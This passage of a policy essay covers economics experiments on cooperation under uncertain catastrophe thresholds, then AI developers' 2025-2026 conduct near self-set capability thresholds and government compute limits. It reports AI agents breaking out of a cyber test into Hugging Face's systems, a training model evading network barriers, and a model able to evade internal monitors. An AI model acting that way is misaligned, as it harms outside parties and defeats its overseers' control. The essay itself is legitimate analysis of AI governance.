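The low range was also an exception to the usual result, because groups facing a threshold of 50 to 150 tokens gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Of the groups facing the range, 80% reached 100 tokens, compared with all of the groups that knew the threshold, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best total for a group with this range was 119 tokens, higher than with certainty, so groups that worked together had no reason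 to give less.

### An unknown threshold compared with none

Even if uncertainty about a threshold weakens cooperation, people might still cooperate more than they would with no threshold at all. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared the poker-chip games with a version in which each chip still benefited everyone but there was no threshold and no €15 loss. Groups bought 49 chips on average without a threshold, 77 when the threshold lay somewhere from 100 to 200, and 151 when it was known to be 150.

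The threat of an uncertain catastrophe raised contributions by more than half. It did little to prevent the catastrophe, because the 77 chips the students bought were still below the lowest possible threshold. The students also got no closer to the total that was best for them. They bought 49% of that total without a threshold, when it was 100 chips, and 39% with an uncertain threshold, when it was 200.

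Warning AI developers that a danger threshold exists could likewise make them somewhat more careful, but not careful enough to avoid crossing it. If the danger increases gradually, a little more caution might still reduce the expected harm.

Players in these games know both the range of possible thresholds and the odds. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), some players knew only the range. The participants, 180 students in Magdeburg, played for euros in the same game that Hurlstone and colleagues later used in Australia. To create odds that nobody knew, the experimenters asked one student in each session to distribute 52 balls among 13 possible thresholds from €0 to €240, without telling the student what the balls were for. A ball drawn at the end decided the threshold.

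Groups contributed €121 on average when they knew the threshold was €120, €101 when every value in the range was equally likely, and €83 when they didn't know the odds. Contributions also varied most in this last condition, from €26 to €118. This is some evidence that ambiguity makes cooperation worse, but the difference between €101 and €83 is not statistically significant after adjusting for how the groups began. A short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* found that in some studies groups did better when they knew the odds, and in others they did about the same.

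When the threshold was uncertain, groups that contributed more in the first round also contributed more in the other nine, whether or not they knew the odds. The least successful group contributed €6 in the first round, and the most successful group that didn't know the odds contributed €14. Proposals predicted later contributions much less well, presumably because they cost nothing. When the odds were unknown, 40% of players said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

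Dannenberg and colleagues see this as a reason for early commitments that require sacrifice. That is plausible, since a sacrifice shows others that they won't be alone in contributing. But the experimenters didn't assign groups to start generously, so the groups that did may have had more cooperative members.

### Taking from a shared pool

In all the experiments described so far, doing nothing leads to catastrophe, because the players have to contribute to prevent it. An AI developer that does nothing doesn't cross a threshold, so its situation is closer to experiments in which people take from a shared resource of unknown size. Each person gains by taking more, but if they take too much together, the resource collapses or they get nothing.

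Dannenberg and colleagues summarise earlier work, including experiments by Rapoport and colleagues in 1992, which found that the less certain people are about the size of a shared resource, the more likely they are to overestimate it and take too much. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that people confuse variation with size, so a more variable amount seems larger on average. Other researchers suggest that people are optimistic, or tend to believe whatever favours them.

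For AI, this would mean that a wider range of possible thresholds makes the safe part of the range look bigger. Suppose developers learn that the threshold might be anywhere from 50 to 250 instead of 100 to 200. The average is still 150, and the lone developer in the earlier example should stop at 75 instead of 100. Developers with this bias might focus more on the possibility of reaching 250 and go further. The models of rivalry explain recklessness without this mistake, so the bias would add to the incentives they describe.

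The resource games still differ from an AI race. When one person takes ten units, fewer are left for everyone else, but if danger begins at a fixed level of capability, one AI company's progress doesn't reduce how far the others can safely go.

The best-known contrary case comes from fishers in Colombia. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020), Rocha, Schill and colleagues invited 256 people from four coastal communities to play a fishing game in groups of four. Each group shared a stock of 50 fish, which reproduced between rounds, and the players could talk. From the seventh round, some groups faced a climate event that made the stock recover much more slowly if it fell below 28 fish. The event was certain for some of these groups and had a 50% chance in every round for others. A third set knew only that the chance was between 10% and 90%.

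All three sets of groups caught fewer fish than groups with no possible climate event, and the effect was strongest when the chance of the event was 50%. Rocha and colleagues also measured cooperation by comparing each person's catch with a fair share of the fish that could be taken safely, and found no significant change. They conclude that telling people about uncertain tipping points matters more than locating those points exactly.

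That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The threshold was always 28 fish, but the players were unsure whether the climate event would happen. The game therefore tested uncertainty about whether there was a danger, not about where it began. A group that kept at least 28 fish was safe either way, so the players had a common target, which Barrett and Dannenberg's students lacked.

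Rocha and colleagues claimed in a 2019 draft that uncertainty produced more cooperation than known odds, but this claim is no longer in the published abstract. In the same draft, they suggested that uncertainty might slow the breakdown of trust because players who can't be sure why the fish are disappearing have less reason to blame each other. That could help a group for a while, but in an AI race it would also help a company that was cheating.

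The experimenters also drew a coloured stone in private to decide whether the climate event had happened. As long as the stock stayed at 28 fish or more, it recovered at the same rate in either case. The fishers could therefore find out only by letting the stock fall below 28, when it might already be too late.

### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game about developing AI. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more unsafe choices they had made. The maximum chance was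 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

The data didn't support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People weren't significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and unsafe development was common even at 90%. People's general attitude to risk also didn't predict their choices.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 80% higher in one version of the analysis. Those who chose unsafe development at the start also tended to keep choosing it. This fits the theory that people are careful only as long as they expect others to be.

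The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point slightly the other way. Since the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

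This game is closer to AI development because it includes a race, but it has no danger threshold. The risk rises gradually with the share of unsafe choices and affects only the player who made them, so the game can't test whether uncertainty about a shared threshold makes rivals more reckless. A direct test would give the winner a prize, let the least careful player determine everyone's risk, and compare a known threshold with narrow and wide ranges of possible thresholds.

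### How much carries over to AI

The choice of participants is one of the smaller problems with these experiments. Students may behave differently from company directors or governments, but the online players in the 2026 experiment were 40 years old on average, and uncertainty also made them less likely to reach the high threshold. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, uncertainty has also been harmful in experiments with and without communication, and when players started with different amounts of money.

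The small stakes matter more, though it is hard to say in which direction. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. People might be much more careful if a mistake could kill them. In the formula for the dividing line, a larger loss allows cooperation over a wider range, while a larger gain from each step narrows that range. AI could make both enormous. Only their ratio matters, and we can't learn from the experiments what it is for AI companies.

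A prize for being first would probably make cooperation harder. In the poker-chip game, not buying an expensive chip saves a student €0.95, however many chips the others buy. In a close race, a small step can change who wins, so taking it may be worth far more than that. Rivals may also fear being left with nothing, while a student could lose at most €10 by buying too many chips.

AI also differs in how individual choices combine. In the poker-chip experiments, everyone's contributions were added together, so a generous student could make up for a selfish one. In Polborn's model, the boldest developer sets the risk, and nobody else's restraint can reduce it. Even with pooled contributions, one student breaking a pledge was enough to make a group fail if it had aimed for exactly 150 chips. An AI race could be even more fragile if its safety depends on the least careful developer.

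Real developers are also unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three of six players had to contribute the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three gave nothing, which left them richer. Once everyone could choose freely, the richer players kept giving less. Letting the players exchange pledges greatly improved their chances of reaching the threshold, because the richer ones could offer to make up the difference. But the threshold in that game was certain, and the richer players weren't trying to beat the poorer ones.

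Finally, players in these games all know the same range for the threshold and see what the others have contributed, and the experimenter announces at the end whether they crossed it. AI developers may disagree about the range, hide their progress, and cross the threshold without noticing. These differences mostly make restraint harder. The experiments therefore support the direction of the theoretical result, that wide uncertainty about a threshold can undo cooperation, but their success rates don't estimate how often AI developers would succeed.

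### Penalties that don't depend on the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries shouldn't rely only on the fear of an uncertain catastrophe. Treaties can give each country another reason to cooperate if the others do. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. If losing trade costs a country more than it would gain by staying out, it will want to join once enough others have.

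The poker-chip game shows how a penalty could work. Suppose the threshold is between 100 and 200 and the other nine students buy 20 chips each. The tenth can save €9.50 by buying only the cheap chips, but this adds a 10% risk of losing €15, so the student gains €8 on average. If anyone who bought fewer than 20 chips had to pay slightly more than €8, all ten students would want to buy 20 as long as the others did. The penalty would make cooperation worthwhile without reducing the uncertainty about the threshold.

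A technical standard can have a similar effect if it becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that used such standards to reduce oil pollution from tankers. A safety standard for AI might spread in the same way if customers or insurers insisted on it, but a company that expected to win everything by moving faster might not care about those customers.

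These proposals come from the history of treaties, and none of the experiments tested them. Applying them to AI would require a way to check whether rivals had complied, which is easier for shipments of chemicals than for research inside a company. The rule also has to be strict enough. A penalty for exceeding a capability of 150 gives developers a clear place to stop, but it won't protect anyone if the danger begins at 120.

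## How AI developers have acted near thresholds they could not locate

Nobody has yet run an experiment in which rivals race for a prize towards a shared threshold that only some of them can locate. The closest substitute is how AI companies acted in 2025 and 2026, when their models came near public thresholds that the companies had set for themselves. The companies often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of these thresholds, and nobody knew how far from it the real danger began.

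### Twice as fast or five times

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. At that pace, a gain like the one from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, would take about four weeks.

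Anthropic sets its threshold at the point where AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In a note on an April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Because of bottlenecks, productivity could double well before the rate of progress does.

METR's autumn estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before put the company roughly at its own threshold. The same estimate for OpenAI would have put it less than halfway to its Critical threshold. This comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines, but two competitors with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions about whether they had crossed a threshold.

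The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. Another level is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace could accumulate in about seven months, before anyone declared the threshold crossed. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement or "several months", and objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator.

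The complaint about lateness is fair for the speed-based sign, which OpenAI itself calls a lagging indicator. The superhuman research agent is supposed to be an earlier sign, but the definition doesn't specify how to test whether an agent qualifies. The post proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has reached two months. That would take the decision away from the company, but two months is about 20 times longer than the longest tasks METR could reliably measure this year, so developers couldn't tell when they were nearing that threshold either.

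### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof can matter more than the definition of the threshold. A model with an unclear test result stays unrestricted if safeguards apply only after someone has shown danger, but is restricted if they apply until someone has shown safety.

OpenAI mostly requires evidence of danger before it requires safeguards. It sets a score in advance for each automated test, and if a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may conclude that no threshold has been crossed and recommend no further action. OpenAI makes some allowance for doubt by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and promising to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. Once a model has crossed one, OpenAI requires evidence of safety instead. A model rated High needs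 adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI allows for doubt more in some fields than in others. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI treats Astra, released in September 2026, as High in biology as a precaution, because the model exceeded the preset score on three of four tests. On one of those three, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, against a preset score of 80%, and passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score to 90%.

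OpenAI found that Astra was below the High threshold for self-improvement. One of the tests used 41 real bugs in research experiments, which had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the preset score. Using the test this way is reasonable, but High is defined by how much the model helps researchers. OpenAI's agents were already running for so long per human workday that each researcher arguably had something like the assistant described in the definition.

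Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to put more of the burden on showing that a model was safe. Under an earlier version, Anthropic could deploy a model without stronger safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The first version, from 2023, specified a sixfold safety margin in scaling. A year later Anthropic reported that its tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. A developer can't keep a measured distance from a threshold without knowing roughly where it is.

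By February 2026 Anthropic was having the same difficulty with self-improvement. Its threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what crossing the threshold would have required, but it did not pause. This is the closest precedent for how a developer acts when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a self-improvement threshold.

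Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In 2025 it extended this approach to large-scale internal use. The extension matters because self-improvement can happen before any release.

### Astra and the Critical line

The best-documented case of a developer near an uncertain threshold concerns cybersecurity. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

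In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High rather than Critical, and the incident didn't settle where the Critical threshold was. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if such an attack wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain "how this threshold works". Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

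Astra was a different model and played no part in the attack. On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training.

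This was less than OpenAI's framework seemed to require. For Critical models, the rule is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still promising the update on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had failed to rule out the Critical level but had not confirmed it, so it could argue that the rule didn't apply yet. It wrote new requirements as it went and continued the work that met them.

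On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical. In tests by OpenAI's experts, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break into a well-protected browser and take control of a well-protected operating system. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser without some of its usual protections, and another 12 to break into the official version. Tests by an outside firm, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges that Irregular classed as "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

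OpenAI chose the stricter classification, although it could have defended a lower one because two successes in its laboratory don't obviously amount to "many" systems. It also decided that its safeguards were good enough, and began releasing Astra two days later.

In the 27 days between the first warning and the release, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened the isolation of its research computers, and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a sample exploit when the ordinary safeguards applied,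 and 92% with the special access meant for defenders.

Despite the uncertainty, OpenAI still made the decision itself. Its leadership agreed with its advisory group's recommendation that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company went ahead while some serious doubts remained. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. Britain's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, though it didn't test whether Astra would.

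Earlier precautionary classifications also led to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them for biological risks. The next month OpenAI announced further safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The precautions for Astra went further because the Critical level also restricts development, and perhaps also because OpenAI had just had a serious accident.

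### Why self-improvement would be harder

OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra in 25 days because the experts could test a cyberattack directly, by giving the model a browser and seeing whether the attack worked. No such test exists for a fivefold acceleration that has to last several months, so OpenAI could confirm one only after spending those months above the threshold.

The safeguards also carry over only in part. Restricting customers' access to exploits reduces the danger from a hacking tool, but not from a model that speeds up research inside the company. Isolating research computers and monitoring what agents do are more relevant, because these measures apply before release. They could stop a model from acting without permission, but they wouldn't slow down research in which the model does exactly what researchers ask.

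OpenAI could also withhold Astra's most dangerous cyber features and still sell a model that was better at everything else, whereas a company that stopped using its best model for AI research would give up the tool that helps it keep pace with its rivals. The Astra case is therefore probably too hopeful a guide to how a company would behave near a self-improvement threshold. But it does show that a company can declare a threshold crossed even when the wording would let it deny this.

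### Anthropic's conditional pause

In January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation (quoted in Lockwood). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

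A month later Anthropic rewrote its policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

Uncertainty about thresholds was one reason Anthropic revised its safety policy. According to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, the company had learned over two years that it was increasingly hard to determine when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes Anthropic as finding thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole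 industry should do. It also introduces a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of all its models, with provisions for external review.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so the newsletter Transformer's headline about the change, "The end of voluntary pauses", goes a little too far. But a company is free to pause without any policy. The earlier promise was valuable because it told rivals and the public what Anthropic would do even when pausing was inconvenient.

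In Polborn's model, the new condition makes sense, because a company that is behind makes nobody safer by stopping. But if every company adopted the condition, at most one would ever have to pause, because at most one can have a significant lead, and in a close race none would. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the pressure to cut safety is also greatest in a close race between companies that know each other's strength.

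Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. Restraint that lasts as long as a rival's restraint can hold in a coordination game, and OpenAI cannot use a careful rival as an excuse to relax. But staying slightly safer than the least careful developer might not be very safe. The clause is also hard to apply to self-improvement, because a rival could use a dangerous model internally for months before OpenAI could confirm it.

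In the laboratory experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg's students pledged much more than they gave when they didn't know the threshold. With its revision, Anthropic similarly backed away from its promise as the thresholds became harder to locate. But the students held back because each chip they contributed hardly changed the risk, whereas Anthropic had several reasons, including competition. We can't tell from one company's change of policy how much each reason mattered.

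### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused or restricted its work several times in the second half of 2026. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers in any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

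On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around the network barriers and gained limited internet access. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

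| What OpenAI held back | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could run code or go online | from July | the Hugging Face attack |
| Astra work below the new security standard | from 7 August | Astra might be Critical |
| Reinforcement learning on models for release | two weeks, by 18 August | both of the above |
| Largest planned training run | until 28 August | both, and a need for more evidence of alignment |
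| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from September | a model had evaded network barriers |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | autumn | more time to meet safety standards |

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now conducts its most advanced training without live internet access because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that these new requirements slow releases. IT之家 also reports a new control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone must still recognise when to give that order.

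### A possible threshold or a visible failure

Only one stop in the table had a possible threshold as its sole stated reason. That stop was partial and came less than a month after a visible failure. OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August the company cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it wrote that the pause followed the attack and served to strengthen its training systems.

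Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI as saying the changes weren't solely a response to the attack. That is plausible, because OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra, which had not been involved. But Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* adds that the attack made the company realise its earlier safety assumptions weren't strong enough. Most likely, the attack made OpenAI take the possible threshold more seriously than it otherwise would have. The same kind of doubt had led to safeguards and reports in the earlier classifications, when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

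Self-improvement is a harder test because the threshold was near and no comparable accident had drawn attention to it. METR found Anthropic's research still accelerating in October, and Cotra thought the company had probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had been able to see much of this in its internal data for months. This suggests that being close to a threshold is not enough to slow a company down.

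OpenAI's stops are also a problem for the simplest models of rivalry, in which a company gains nothing by holding back alone. If it had stopped completely for the two weeks in summer and the 11 days in September, while a rival's software kept doubling every 4.5 months, the rival would have gained about 13%. In Polborn's contest, a lead of that size wins 59% of the time if α is 3, and 98% of the time if α is 30. A company that believed α was 30 would have had a strong reason to keep going.

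The pauses were only partial, so the real cost was smaller. OpenAI also had its own reason to accept that cost, because it faces the lawsuits, angry customers and investigations if its agents break into another company. A catastrophe that would strike every developer equally, as in Tan's model, gives a company much less reason to be the one that stops. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies try to avoid accidents they would be blamed for, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a danger they all share.

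Other pressures make the motives harder to separate. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of a creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. An open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", and another essay by Amodei in September added to the public pressure on developers to slow down. In August, OpenAI began to describe its conduct as "pacing". The arguments may have persuaded it, or it may have adopted a convenient term for delays it couldn't avoid.

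In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union, so some of its caution may have been legal compliance. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have made it more cautious, because investors dislike scandals, or less cautious, because they also dislike seeing a company fall behind a rival.

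Nearly all the evidence about the pauses also comes from the company that paused. OpenAI reports that its new security work caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outsiders can't check how much of the stopped work would have gone ahead otherwise. Some of it may have had to wait anyway while engineers repaired the systems the agents had broken through. Companies also have little reason to disclose times when they suspected they were near a threshold and carried on.

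## How governments set limits without knowing the threshold

A government can require all companies to show restraint that none of them would gain from showing alone. But it has to decide where to set the limit, and it usually knows even less than the companies about where the danger begins. Setting the limit too low means losing useful technology and tempting companies to evade the rule, while a limit above the danger threshold won't protect anyone even if every company complies.

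### Why the limit belongs below the best estimate

The lone developer's example also applies to a regulator, with a catastrophe again causing 100 in further harm. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, the best estimate is 150, but a limit of 150 leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe even if everyone obeys it.

In practice, some companies won't stay within the limit. Suppose that half the time the leading company ends up 20 points over it, because it cheats or misjudges how capable its model is.

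| Limit | Risk if everyone complies | Average payoff | Risk with overshoots | Average payoff with overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 25 | 60% | 3 |
| 120 | 20% | 76 | 30% | 60 |
| 100 | 0% | 100 | 10% | 88 |
| 80 | 0% | 80 | 0% | 90 |
| 60 | 0% | 60 | 0% | 70 |

The best limit is 100 with full compliance and 80 with overshoots. Both are well below the best estimate of the threshold because going slightly too far is worse than stopping slightly too early.

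If the threshold really is 150, a limit of 80 gives up almost half of the capability that would have been safe. The last 20 points of margin, from 100 down to 80, raise the average payoff only from 88 to 90. If a catastrophe did less than 80 in further harm instead of 100, a limit of 100 would do better than one of 80.

An even lower limit can backfire. Suppose a limit of 60 is so unpopular that, one time in four, a company moves abroad or works in secret and goes to 150. The risk of catastrophe is then 12.5%, higher than with a limit of 100, and the average payoff falls to 59. Trade penalties like those Barrett and Dannenberg describe would help prevent this.

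### Laws that count computing power

The EU, California and New York use the computing power that went into training a model to decide which developers have extra legal duties, but they haven't capped how capable a model can be.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and under the Act's timetable it has been able to fine developers since August 2026. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, with stricter requirements for companies that earn more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also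 uses 10^26.

A compute line is very useful under uncertainty because a company can work out before training whether it will cross the line, without testing for an ability that might stay hidden. The line also covers many harmless models, but the burden this adds is mostly paperwork.

A compute threshold tracks self-improvement poorly, though, because better software gets more capability out of the same chips. If software doubled in quality every 4.5 months and saved as much computing power in training as in use, then after about 15 months a developer could train a model that takes 10^26 operations today with only 10^25. California's threshold would no longer cover it. A fixed threshold would become outdated even faster during a takeoff. If each doubling took 24% less time than the last, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the same saving would take only about 11 months.

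Training compute also excludes most of the research that AI does. A company that uses ten times as many copies of an existing model for research adds little or nothing to the training total. California's law partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, software would improve by nearly 60% between summaries.

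As of December, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, one of the bill's sponsors outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand.

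A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to override those laws has been a statute. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) still think states may move faster, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

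Uncertainty about the threshold is an argument for letting states set their own limits. At the panel Keith describes, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposal that would override state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". With a doubling time of 4.5 months, software would improve 256-fold in that time. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow up to fifty sets of rules, but if Congress set the limit in the wrong place, no state could correct it until the three years were up.

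### Forecasts, audits and promises

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they are complying with the AI Act, deals with uncertainty more directly. Signatories define tiers of risk by capabilities they can measure, including at least one tier their model hasn't reached. They estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for weak tests and for improvements after testing.

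This is the same kind of margin as in the regulator's example, although each company proposes its own. Governments can also use forecasts to start preparing before anyone could detect a takeoff. But even METR's team didn't foresee this year's speed-up at Anthropic. A forecast that reflects this uncertainty might therefore give a range of several years, and a government would have to prepare for the early end of it.

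Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or reported what it found, without knowing where the danger begins. But an audit can't make a badly placed threshold safe. If a company's rules require a halt once AI research is going five times as fast, but the danger begins at three times, the company could pass every audit and still cause a catastrophe.

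The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on audits, but no law backs them. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump and the president of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers": companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

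The accord covers training, so it applies even to models that the public never sees. However, it sets no capability level at which a company must stop, and it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it cannot be enforced in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

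The signatories agreed to develop shared standards, and the accord leaves open that Congress might later turn the four layers into law. If the signatories agree on one test for automated research and one auditor with access to unreleased models, the accord could make up for the differences between company frameworks. Until then, it mostly commits companies to practices that the most careful of them already followed.

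Some members of Congress want much more, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. The law firm expects divided government to make the outcome uncertain. A ban would have to define superintelligence carefully, because the official term now covers chatbots too. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

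### A ceiling far below any suspected threshold

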